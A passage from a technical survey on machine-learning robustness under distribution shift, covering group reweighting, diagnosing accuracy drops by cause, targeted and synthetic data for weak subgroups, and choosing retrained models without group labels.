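The method also corrects the composition of each batch. Questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to training, and some tasks have many more of them, so a task can have a high weight but little influence. The sampler keeps the useful questions in the intended proportions. In tests with three and nine tasks, accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 points higher than with GRPO, and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a stronger baseline. Average accuracy remained competitive.

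In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group questions without task labels, using how often the model has recently solved them in eight attempts. The groups change as the model improves. Each group's weight grows exponentially with its average loss, which they smooth over time so that one noisy batch has little effect. In a small study on mathematics problems, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with the smoothed version. The smoothed version spread its weight over about 24 groups, compared with about 12 for the simpler form.

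In Panaganti and colleagues' main experiments, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for one with 8 billion. The gains of 9% to 13% that the paper reports are relative, and the scores cover all problems rather than the worst group. They got similar gains without reweighting the groups, by having the model make more attempts at hard questions and fewer at easy ones while keeping the total number of attempts the same.

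Other recent methods also restrain the weights. *TPO* (2026), which trains models on people's preferences between answers, uses the exponential update of Sagawa and colleagues, then moves the weights back to within a fixed distance of the groups' original proportions so that no group can dominate completely. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, which trains a model to learn from several others, adds statistics that limit the influence of extreme losses.

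## Collecting or generating data for the hard region

Reweighting can't supply a kind of input that the source data lacks, and it does little against a conditional shift. Both cases require new data. Labels from the target usually cost far more than another round of training, so it is worth finding out why accuracy fell before collecting them.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy by cause

DISDE, the method that Cai and colleagues use to split a drop in performance into three parts, needs some labelled data from both populations. The difficulty is that one can compare how labels depend on inputs in the two populations only for inputs that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution with density

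s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where p and q are the densities of the source and the target. It is high where an input is common in both populations and zero where either population lacks it. The calculation then goes from source to target in three steps:

1. Change the mix of inputs from the source's to the shared one, but keep the source's relation between input and label. Loss rises here if inputs that were already hard in the source have become more common.
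2. Keep the shared mix and switch to the target's relation between input and label. This change in loss measures the conditional shift.
3. Change the mix of inputs from the shared one to the target's. Loss rises here if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or missing in the source.

The three changes add up to the whole drop. Suppose there are three kinds of people, and the source has none of kind C.

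| Kind | Source share | Target share | Shared share | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 0% | Unknown | 50% |

The average error is 15% in the source, 18% on the shared mix with the source's error rates, 22% on the shared mix with the target's error rates, and 37.5% in the target. Of the total rise of 22.5 points, 3 come from moving from the source to the shared mix, 4 from the conditional shift, and 15.5 from moving from the shared mix to the target. Reweighting the source data would address mainly the first 3 points. It makes sense here to collect labels for people of kind C.

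In practice p and q are unknown, so the method trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as in the earlier estimates of target error. Suppose the two samples are the same size, and let π be the classifier's probability that an input came from the target. The method then weights each source example in proportion to π and each target example in proportion to 1 − π. These weights are more stable than density ratios. A source example with π = 0.99 has a density ratio of 99, which could dominate an average, but its weight here is only 0.99.

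Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. The shared distribution could also be defined differently, though they found that the choice of definition did not affect their conclusions much.

#### Three census cases

To test the method, Cai and colleagues trained random forests to predict employment from census data. They built each shift themselves, so they knew the correct diagnosis.

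| Training data | Main cause of the drop | Remedy | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Older people are rare in the source | Reweight the source data | 69% | 80% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | Older people are missing from the source | Add data from all ages | 66% | 73% |
| West Virginia, without education | Conditional shift | Add education as a variable | 61% | 70% |

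In the first two cases, the target was the general population. Young people's employment is easier to predict because most of them are still studying. Reweighting gained 11 points and new data gained only 7, but this doesn't make reweighting the better remedy, because the source data in the second case had no older people to reweight. Age was the variable that best separated source from target in that case, so the researchers also knew whom to survey.

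In the third case, the target is Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The split revealed a conditional shift but not the missing variable, so a practitioner would have needed subject knowledge to think of education. With education added, a new model trained only on West Virginia was 70% accurate in Maryland. Adding a column to existing data can be much cheaper than labelling enough people in a new state to train a model.

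Conditional shift seems to be the usual problem in tables of this kind. Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the same split to 169 source-target pairs on which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of them, conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop. Its share varied widely between cases, at 89% for an income model moved from California to Puerto Rico and 13% for a New York health insurance model moved from 2010 to 2017.

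The split can also explain why a remedy fails. DANN, a method for adapting networks to new domains, uses unlabelled target images to make the embeddings of source and target hard to tell apart. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues found that DANN reduced the loss from the shift in embeddings, as intended, but the loss from the change in how embeddings relate to labels grew. DANN was no more accurate on the target than ERM.

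### New data from a hard region

If the diagnosis calls for new data, the practitioner still has to decide where to collect it. Ali and colleagues simulate a practitioner with a limited budget for labels:

1. Train a model on data from only some of the groups, and keep a calibration set from the same groups.
2. Take a first test set that contains all the groups, and use the scan described earlier to find the region where the model's errors rank highest.
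3. Add new labelled examples from that region to the training set, and retrain.
4. Measure the error on a second test set.

They compare this with adding the same amount of data either by drawing at random from the target or by taking neighbours of the individual test points with the highest errors. None of the methods uses the group labels, so the scan can find a missing group only if its members lie close together in embedding space.

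#### Poverty mapping

The first task is to predict wealth from satellite images of 23 countries. Cameroon, Ghana, Malawi and Zimbabwe were missing from the original training set. Each candidate region was a ball around a test image in the network's embedding space and could contain only a limited share of the target. The table gives the mean squared error on the four missing countries, averaged over ten trials.

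| Largest region allowed | Data from the region | Hardest points | Random data | No new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.303 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| 15% | 0.304 | 0.328 | 0.324 | 0.333 |
| 20% | 0.308 | 0.323 | 0.330 | 0.333 |
| 25% | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| 30% | 0.293 | 0.326 | 0.323 | 0.333 |

At the largest size, data from the region cut the error by 12%, compared with 3% for random data and 2% for the hardest points. The gap between region and random data is about five standard errors if the trials are independent, so it is unlikely to be noise.

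The choice of data mattered less for the average error over all 23 countries. At the largest size, this error was 0.209 with data from the region, 0.227 with random data and 0.259 with no new data. Random data thus gave almost two thirds of the improvement in average error that data from the region gave, but only a quarter of the improvement on the four missing countries.

Ali and colleagues call the error on these four countries out-of-domain error, but after retraining, the countries are probably no longer absent from the training data. The new examples come from a population that includes the four countries, and the scan is meant to find images like theirs. The experiment shows that targeted labels help a model adapt to new countries that one can sample. It doesn't test the retrained model on a fifth country that contributed no examples.

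#### Amazon reviews

The second task is to predict a review's star rating from its text, and the new groups are users with no reviews in the original training set. Ali and colleagues repeated the search with weak labels, which gave a range of possible ratings. The next table gives accuracy on the new users, averaged over five trials.

| Ratings per label in the search | Largest region allowed | Data from the region | Hardest points | Random data | No new data |
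|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 5% | 72.32% | 72.05% | 72.11% | 72.04% |
| 1 (exact) | 10% | 72.60% | 72.34% | 72.30% | 72.04% |
| 1 (exact) | 15% | 72.67% | 72.54% | 72.32% | 72.04% |
| 1.2 on average | 5% | 72.51% | 72.26% | 72.30% | 72.10% |
| 1.2 on average | 10% | 72.68% | 72.39% | 72.50% | 72.10% |
| 1.2 on average | 15% | 72.72% | 72.64% | 72.55% | 72.10% |
| 1.5 on average | 5% | 72.35% | 72.23% | 72.19% | 71.99% |
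| 1.5 on average | 10% | 72.43% | 72.37% | 72.36% | 72.14% |
| 1.5 on average | 15% | 72.44% | 72.51% | 72.44% | 71.86% |

Every gain is below one percentage point. With exact labels, data from the region always gave the largest gain, but at the 15% limit it beat the hardest examples by 0.13 percentage points, less than the standard deviation between trials for the hardest examples (0.38 percentage points). With the vaguest labels and the largest regions, the hardest examples did slightly better. Ali and colleagues suggest that vague labels and large sets may together act as a kind of regularization for the hardest-examples method.

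With exact labels, accuracy in the hard region rose by about two points, for example from 43.9% to 45.8% at the 5% limit. That is still very low, so either too little data was added or these reviews are hard to rate from their text alone.

#### COVID-19 forecasts

In the third experiment, Ali and colleagues collected no extra labels and used the hard regions only to choose the past data for each local model. The task was to forecast the share of people testing positive in each US county from recent case numbers, doctor visits and survey answers. They fitted local models to five recent hard regions, along with a model for all counties, and combined them in four ways: averaging the forecasts, weighting them by fit to later data (stacking), fitting a single model that stays close to all the others (multi-task), or using the model for the nearest region.

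The figures are median errors relative to a forecast of no change from the previous week, so lower is better. A single global model scored 0.791.

| Largest region allowed | Choice of counties | Averaging | Stacking | Multi-task | Nearest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of counties | Hard region | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.786 |
| 1/4 of counties | Hardest counties | 0.823 | 0.881 | 0.807 | 0.802 |
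| 1/4 of counties | Random | 0.824 | 0.817 | 0.811 | 0.818 |
| 1/5 of counties | Hard region | 0.796 | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| 1/5 of counties | Hardest counties | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.807 | 0.805 |
| 1/5 of counties | Random | 0.828 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.819 |
| 1/6 of counties | Hard region | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.807 | 0.834 |
| 1/6 of counties | Hardest counties | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.802 | 0.834 |
| 1/6 of counties | Random | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.813 | 0.819 |

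When regions could contain up to a quarter of the counties, local models beat the global one in three of the four versions, by at most 0.005. When the limit was a fifth, they never beat it, and when it was a sixth, the best version tied with it. At the smallest size, using the model for the nearest region was worse than choosing counties at random. Regions did clearly better than the hardest counties under averaging and stacking at every size, but there was little difference between them under the other two methods.

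Ali and colleagues found that the stacked models had lower errors than the global model within the hard regions. A practitioner who wanted only the best national forecast would still have had little reason to switch from the global model.

### Why a region can beat the hardest points

A single point can have a high error because the model fails on inputs like it, or because its label is wrong or its outcome was unusual. Averaging the error over a region cancels much of the noise from wrong labels and unusual outcomes. Ali and colleagues describe the region as a regularizer, which adds some bias because a ball will not match the true hard group exactly, but reduces variance.

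Suppose a hard region contains 1,000 of 10,000 target points. Error scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring points, only about 330 come from the hard region. The other 670 are ordinary points with unusually high scores, and new data collected near them would mostly be ordinary too.

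If the average score in the region is 3 instead of 1, about 825 of the 1,000 hardest points come from it, and choosing individual points works nearly as well. This is consistent with what Ali and colleagues expected, that regions help most when the signal is fairly weak but the hard group is large. It also fits the poverty results, where the hardest points were no more useful than random data.

However, a region has to resemble the real hard group. If the missing users' reviews are scattered throughout the embedding space, as they may be for Amazon, any ball that contains many of them will also contain many familiar reviews.

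### Looking for a changed relation

The scan looks for high errors, whatever their cause. In the study that introduced the WhyShift benchmark, Liu, Wang and colleagues look specifically for inputs whose relation to the label has changed:

1. Train a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs, and use its probabilities to weight both samples towards the shared distribution of DISDE.
2. Fit one model, f_P, to the weighted source data and another, f_Q, to the weighted target data.
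3. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts the size of the difference between them, |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)|.
4. Return the leaves of the tree where the predicted difference is at least b, a threshold that the user sets.

The weighting limits the comparison to inputs found in both populations, and the tree describes the region as a short list of conditions. The model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 was trained on 20,000 people in California and used in Puerto Rico. For this model, the region consisted mostly of college-educated people with full-time jobs in fields such as management, business and education.

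#### 250 labels from the region

Liu, Wang and colleagues then added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, drawn either from this region or at random from all of Puerto Rico. They did this for logistic regression, a neural network and three kinds of tree ensemble. The examples from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random ones did. As in the poverty experiment, the amount of data was equal, so the difference must come from which people were labelled.

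The saving is smaller than it looks, because the search needs target labels. Fitting f_Q takes a labelled sample from Puerto Rico, and the researchers had 4,000 people from there. Someone who could afford only 250 labels in total could not have relied on this method to find the region. The result suggests using the method for a second round of labelling, after a first round has shown where the two populations disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

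#### A missing variable

The region also suggested a cause. Jobs of this kind depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. Liu, Wang and colleagues went back to the census database and added each person's English proficiency to the data.

| Variables | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 points |
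| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 points |

The new variable raised accuracy by 8.3 points in Puerto Rico but by 0.1 in California, so a developer who judged variables only on Californian data would have discarded it. It brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where the original model's accuracy had fallen by 9.9 points. Most of that drop was also due to conditional shift, but the shift evidently had a different cause. A variable can fix a conditional shift between two populations only if it accounts for the difference between them.

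#### When only a few labels are affordable

Even a few dozen target labels can help if the model starts from a suitable representation. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), Zeng, Liu and colleagues write each row of a table as text, embed it with a language model and train a small neural network on the embeddings. They then fine-tune the network on 32 labelled examples from the target state.

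On a task about public health insurance, this improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points across 2,550 pairs of states and by 5.4 points across the worst 500. The gain was larger where DISDE attributed more of the drop to conditional shift, so a practitioner with several target sites could use that breakdown to decide where to collect labels first. Zeng and colleagues also tested how to divide 64 labels between fine-tuning and choosing settings. On two of three tasks, using half for each was clearly better than using all 64 to choose settings.

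### Synthetic examples for weak slices

When real examples are too rare or expensive to collect, a practitioner can generate synthetic ones. The potential benefit is clearest for a class with almost no data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) trains models to detect security flaws in code. Its combined dataset contained only 21 examples of hard-coded credentials, such as a password written into a program. With synthetic examples added, accuracy on this flaw rose from 0.60 to 0.83. Accuracy on code injection, which was already 0.96, rose only slightly.

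The contrast is weak evidence for targeting, because a class at 0.96 can gain at most 0.04. The comparison is also between training with and without synthetic data, and overall accuracy rose too, from 0.767 to 0.874. To isolate the benefit of targeting, one would compare the targeted examples with an equal number spread over all the flaws.

A slice description can specify what data to generate. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera convert each image into a list of objects and their attributes, then use logic programs to learn rules that fit the misclassified images but not the correctly classified ones. One of their test cases is a utility bike, which is rare in the training data and looks like a mountain bike. For a dataset of computer-rendered vehicles, a program can render as many new images matching the rule as needed. For real photographs,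 they had created the weak slices by withholding images, so they could take additional images from the existing dataset. Continued training on data chosen using the rules considerably reduced misclassifications.

A fall in errors after extra training is weak evidence for the rules, since more training on any images might also have helped. Rendered vehicles are an unusually easy case because the generator can produce exactly the missing object, whereas a hospital has no comparable program for generating X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains.

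#### Targeted against general augmentation

*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares targeted synthetic data with a larger amount of general data. Its method, TADA, selects the training images that a network does not learn early in training, which is similar to how JTT selects examples. A diffusion model (a type of image generator) then makes new versions of those images with the same content but different noise.

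Augmenting only this 30% to 40% of the training data consistently worked better than augmenting all of it, with improvements of up to 2.8% on standard image benchmarks. Synthetic versions of the easy images therefore didn't help, or even did harm. This is strong evidence against generating data indiscriminately, though a comparison with augmenting a random 30% to 40% of the images would test more directly whether targeting the hard ones matters. The benchmarks measure overall accuracy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the worst group improved.

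#### When the generator is the weak point

A generator can fail on the same inputs as the classifier. In *Beyond Real Data* (2025), a diffusion model trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object supplied extra images for a classifier. More synthetic data improved accuracy when the generator's images were close to the real distribution. The generator reproduced some classes more faithfully than others, which affected the classifier's accuracy on each class. A generator is likely to reproduce a group badly if that group is rare in its training data, which is a problem when that group is the reason for generating data.

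*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports limited gains from several image generators. In one comparison, a classifier scored 77.48 with real data alone and 75.41 with added images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion generator. In another experiment, the researchers started with 500 real images per class and used each generator to bring every class up to 2,000. They did the same with AugMix, which only distorts and blends existing images. AugMix is a useful control because a generator that does no better at the same dataset size adds little new information.

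The paper also describes a check that a practitioner could run before retraining. The researchers selected about 50 good synthetic images for each method and gave them to classifiers trained on real data. If a classifier already classifies nearly all of them correctly, it probably has little to learn from them.

### Correcting a slice without new data

A description of a weak slice can also guide the reuse of held-out data. LADDER, by Ghosh and colleagues, turns a model's errors into hypotheses in words and then uses them to correct the model. For each hypothesis, such as reliance on chest drains, it scores how well each held-out image matches the attribute, converts the score to a probability and marks the attribute as present if the probability is above 0.5. These marks replace human group labels. LADDER then builds a balanced held-out set for each attribute and refits the network's final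 layer on it, as in deep feature reweighting (DFR).

The result is one final layer per hypothesis. For a new image, LADDER uses the layer for the best-matching hypothesis. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the medical datasets, the worst group is patients with collapsed lungs but no chest drain, or patients with breast cancer or another abnormality but no calcium deposits.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | LADDER |
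|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 60.3% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Mammograms (RSNA) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Mammograms (VinDr) | 45.6% | 67.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

DFR is the closest comparison, although it needs true group labels. LADDER beat it by 1.8 to 5.7 points on four datasets and by 14.4 points on the fifth. This may be because LADDER can correct several shortcuts separately, while DFR balances a single list of groups. Ghosh and colleagues report a spread of 0.0 over three random seeds for every medical result, which doesn't really show how much the results would vary.

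LADDER needs good descriptions. On Waterbirds, changing the image-captioning program raised its worst-group accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1%. However, if the held-out data contain no patients without drains, LADDER may identify the problem correctly but lack the data to fix it.

### Training data for a language model's weaknesses

Developers of language models can easily generate new training questions that target whatever a model does badly. Extra questions would probably help somewhat even without a diagnosis of the model's weaknesses, so testing whether targeting helps requires a control that uses untargeted questions.

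*EvalTree* (2025) sorts the questions in a benchmark into a tree of capabilities, from broad to narrow, and finds the branches where a model scores poorly. To test the diagnosis, the paper uses a second language model to generate training questions, guided either by a randomly chosen weakness or by a description of the benchmark's overall capability. Questions generated from the weaknesses EvalTree found were slightly more useful for training than questions sampled from the set used for the diagnosis. The paper presents these experiments as a proof of concept.

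#### Diagnosing parts of an answer

A question can be too coarse a unit. A wrong answer in mathematics may come from the wrong equation, an arithmetic slip or missing units, and each calls for different training. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, therefore use rubrics, which are lists of separate requirements for a good answer. CRAFT has five steps:

1. A language model judges whether each answer meets each requirement.
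2. Another model writes a short description of the capability that each requirement tests.
3. The method groups these descriptions into a tree and computes the pass rate at every node.
4. It selects nodes with low pass rates at any level, provided that they contain more than 30 requirements. Once it selects a node, it excludes those above and below it.
5. For each selected node, a language model generates 40 questions, and a teacher model answers them.

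Gupta and colleagues compared CRAFT with EvalTree and with questions generated from random examples in the same field. Each method was limited to 1,000 training examples and used the same teacher and training settings. They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on six finance and seven legal benchmarks that they had not used in the diagnosis.

In finance, CRAFT had the highest average for all four models. In law, it had the highest for three, and its score for the fourth was within the normal variation of the best alternative. The studies of synthetic images mostly lack this comparison, which favours targeting. The variation comes from running each trained model several times, so it does not show how much the results would change if the researchers regenerated the data and retrained the models. The averages also cover whole fields, so a higher average does not establish that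 the diagnosed weaknesses improved.

Some of the selected nodes probably look weak partly by chance. If a model's true pass rate is 60%, its measured rate on 31 independent requirements has a standard error of almost 9 points, and CRAFT picks the nodes with the lowest measured rates from a large tree. Such false alarms would waste part of the budget, so testing the nodes on held-out requirements first might improve the targeting.

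#### Another model's weaknesses as a control

*Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) trains small models that operate a computer, using tasks generated from a report on each model's failures. To check whether the diagnosis matters, the researchers also trained each model on data generated from other models' reports. The data helped most when the report described the model's own weaknesses. A general benefit of difficult tasks would not easily explain this result, since both sets of data targeted some model's failures.

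The paper also tests generating data in repeated rounds. Without a weakness report, this worked no better than generating all the data at once. The value of more data seemed to depend on whether the new tasks still matched problems the model had not yet solved.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) also reassesses the model's weaknesses as the model changes. Its method, KITE, uses a statistical model from educational testing that estimates which skills a student has mastered from a pattern of right and wrong answers. This is more informative than counting failures, because one question may require several skills. KITE describes the weakest skills in words and generates new instructions for them. Simply making the generator's output more random varied the wording but did not reliably produce useful training examples.

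Targeting is harder to evaluate when it is part of a larger change. *IndustryLLM* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, adapts a language model to industrial purchasing and devotes part of its synthetic data to questions that the model often gets wrong. Exact matches rose by 2.97 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.11 to 3.86) on the task of turning buyers' requests into structured specifications. But that comparison measures the effect of adding a whole corpus of about 100 billion tokens, including technical standards, sales records and rewritten documents, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the targeted questions.

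## Choosing among retrained models without group labels

Retraining produces many candidate models, because every method has settings to choose. JTT, for example, needs a stopping time for the first model, a weight for the flagged examples and a learning rate. Practitioners usually choose the model that scores best on a validation set, and many methods that train without group labels still use group labels for this choice. When Park and colleagues compared methods, they picked the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from one point in training) with the highest worst-group accuracy for every method, even those that otherwise use no group labels.

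How a model is selected can matter more than how it is trained. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each of seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Selecting by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group labels on the training set made much less difference. When group labels were available for selection, the best method that also trained with them reached 80.5%, and the best that didn't reached 76.2%. Under the same selection rule, JTT scored 74.1% and plain ERM 73.5%, so some of the reported gains from training methods may come from selection.

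Joshi and colleagues found that the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings gave. On UrbanCars, a dataset with several shortcuts, they tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and improved on an earlier study's worst-group results by 23% on average.

To see how the rules can disagree, suppose that 80% of validation images show landbirds, and that 95% of the images of each type of bird show it on its usual background.

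| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Average | Worst class | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 75% | 95% | 50% | **96.8%** | 92.8% | 50% |
| B | 96% | 88% | 95% | 78% | 95.3% | **94.2%** | 78% |
| C | 92% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 92.1% | 91.9% | **88%** |

Choosing by average accuracy leads to model A, although it misclassifies half of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land make up only 1% of the images, so model C's 38-point gain on them raises its average by less than 0.4 points.

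### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is the lowest per-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. In the table, this measure selects model B. Waterbirds on land are 1% of all images but 5% of waterbird images, so they count five times as much in the accuracy of their class as in the average accuracy.

Yang and colleagues tested this rule in SubpopBench, their benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They recorded validation scores throughout training and used each rule to decide when to stop. The table shows how many percentage points lower the worst-group test accuracy was under each rule than if training had stopped at the best possible moment. The first column of figures is an average over six datasets. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

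| Stop at the best | Six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Gap between class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Worst-class accuracy also worked well for choosing the other settings. Replacing worst-group accuracy with it cost less than 2 points on average.

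The rule is less reliable for any single model than these averages suggest, since the loss on CelebA had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The rule also helps little when the weak group is a small part of a large class. In the invented example, landbirds on water are 4% of all images and 5% of landbirds, so a model that failed only on them would score almost as high on worst-class accuracy as on average accuracy.

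Average accuracy can be a good rule for selecting models if the validation set is balanced. Jo and colleagues ran their reweighting method, POTER, on Waterbirds without group labels and selected models by average validation accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% for the version with group labels. But the official validation set has far more images from the rare groups than ordinary source data would, and they claim this result only for validation data that represent the test distribution.

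### Accuracy on inferred groups

A method that infers groups for the training set can also infer them for the validation set. The practitioner can then choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst inferred group. Pezeshki and colleagues designed XRM to label both sets for this reason.

Garg and colleagues use a version of this rule to decide how many times to split their neural classification trees, which sort each class into easy and hard branches. They group the validation images by the branch that the model predicts for them after the first split. The score is the lowest accuracy over these branches. A deeper tree is acceptable if

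new score ≥ p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the best score so far and n is the number of images in the worst branch. If the new score is too low, splitting stops and the procedure returns the depth with the highest score.

Suppose the best score is 80%. With 100 images in the worst branch, the tolerance is 7.8 points, so a deeper tree needs at least 72.2%. With 400 images, the tolerance halves and the tree needs at least 76.1%. A small drop that could easily be noise therefore doesn't end the search. Garg and colleagues call this a Wilson tolerance, but the formula is the simpler normal approximation, which allows no drop at all when the best score is 100%.

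On CelebA, a second split would have lowered average worst-group test accuracy from 86.1% to 82.0%, and the rule chose the shallower tree in four of five runs.

The score is useful for ranking models but not for estimating their worst-group accuracy. Every image in a branch gets the same predicted class, so a branch's accuracy is the share of its images that belong to that class, whereas worst-group accuracy is the share of a real group that the model classifies correctly. For the CelebA trees with one split, the score was 70.2% on the validation set.

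Garg and colleagues compared the score with true worst-group accuracy across training checkpoints. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put the checkpoints in the same order, was between 0.87 and 0.92 on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, 0.71 on skin lesions, and only 0.43 on the digits with few 8s. In that last dataset, the first model classifies many of the 8s correctly, so they end up in the easy branch and the hard branch no longer matches the weak group. The rule therefore works worst when the inferred groups are wrong, and the score can't be used to detect this.

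#### Scoring the groups before retraining

Tuning methods such as JTT and EIIL takes a lot of compute because testing each way of inferring groups normally requires training another model. With 16 settings for the inference step and 16 for retraining, a full search would train 256 final models.

Joshi and colleagues propose scoring the inferred groups directly by how accurately they separate majority from minority examples. The practitioner then retrains only with the highest-scoring groups, which in this example means training 16 final models. Joshi and colleagues estimate that this reduces the compute needed for selection by a factor of about 100. In their tests, more accurate groups generally led to higher worst-group accuracy, though the relation was somewhat weaker for one method.

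This saves computation, but the score still requires a validation set with group labels. The most accurate groups are also not always the most useful. For example, removing the waterbirds on water from JTT's flagged set made the set purer but lowered worst-group accuracy.

### Selection after refitting the last layer

Retraining the last layer can fix a checkpoint's low worst-group accuracy if its embedding is good enough. Choosing a checkpoint before retraining may therefore discard the one that would have been best afterwards.

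ProME (August 2026), the method of Wang and colleagues, reverses the order:

1. Save the network at fixed points in training, and also keep the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy so far.
2. Freeze each saved network and fit a new final layer on the validation set, with equal weight for every group.
3. Choose the strength of the L2 penalty by cross-validation, then refit the layer on the whole validation set.
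4. Select the network and final layer that together have the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

On CelebA, refitting a single saved checkpoint gave 86.9% worst-group accuracy. Choosing among several refitted checkpoints gave 89.3% when they came from fixed points in training and 89.9% when they came from random points.

The Waterbirds results are weaker evidence for refitting before choosing a model. Four versions of the first training stage differed by 12.2 points before refitting and by only 1.25 points afterwards. The best version before refitting was also the best afterwards, so choosing before refitting would have picked the same one. Refitting mainly made the choice less important, as it did on CivilComments, where the spread shrank from 10.0 points to 0.3.

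ProME scores each final layer on the same group-labelled images used to fit it, which could favour an overfitted layer. This does not inflate the reported test accuracy, which comes from other images, but a separate split for step 4 might lead to better choices.

### When the validation set is small

Even with correct group labels, worst-group accuracy can be a poor guide if the worst group has very few examples. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes an experiment with only two minority examples in the validation set, and warns that a long search may find a model that gets both right by luck. Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of classifying any minority example correctly. Each then has a 25% chance of getting both right, and if 16 candidates err independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one does so.

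*ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares tuning on the worst group's loss with tuning on the overall loss, for algorithms that aim to do well on many groups at once. With 26,000 training examples per run, tuning on the worst group's loss improved that loss. With 260, it sometimes gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning on the overall loss. The paper recommends tuning on the overall loss when validation data are scarce.

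That advice need not conflict with the losses of 10 to 24 points that Idrissi and colleagues found, because the two results cover different conditions. Average accuracy is precise but can favour a model that relies on a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy measures the right thing but is noisier, and the case for using it improves as the shortcut gets stronger and the worst group's sample gets larger. Worst-class accuracy is a reasonable compromise, because a class usually has many more examples than its smallest group.

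### Validation on a few target labels

All the rules so far use source data, so they assume that a model that does well on the source groups will also do well in the target. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in WhyShift with the model that predicts income in California and is then used in Puerto Rico. They trained 22 algorithms with 200 combinations of settings each and compared four ways of choosing among them:

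- highest average accuracy on Californian validation data
- smallest difference in performance between Californian subgroups
- highest accuracy in the worst Californian subgroup
- highest average accuracy on labelled data from Puerto Rico

The three Californian selection rules gave similar accuracy in Puerto Rico. Choosing models with labels from Puerto Rico clearly improved the DRO methods and the tree ensembles, but it did little for methods that rebalance classes or groups.

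The first three rules understandably gave similar results, because most of the drop came from a conditional shift. Across all the trained models, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. When the researchers instead created a covariate shift, from mostly younger to mostly older Californians, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy, so source validation is much more useful under covariate shift.

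Choosing between two models takes fewer labels than training one. Suppose model D is right and model E wrong on 8% of target examples, and the reverse is true on 4%. With labels for 100 random target examples, D has about an 85% chance of scoring higher than E, and with 400, about 99%. A search over hundreds of candidates needs more labels, because some poor ones will score well by chance.

### What a better worst group can cost

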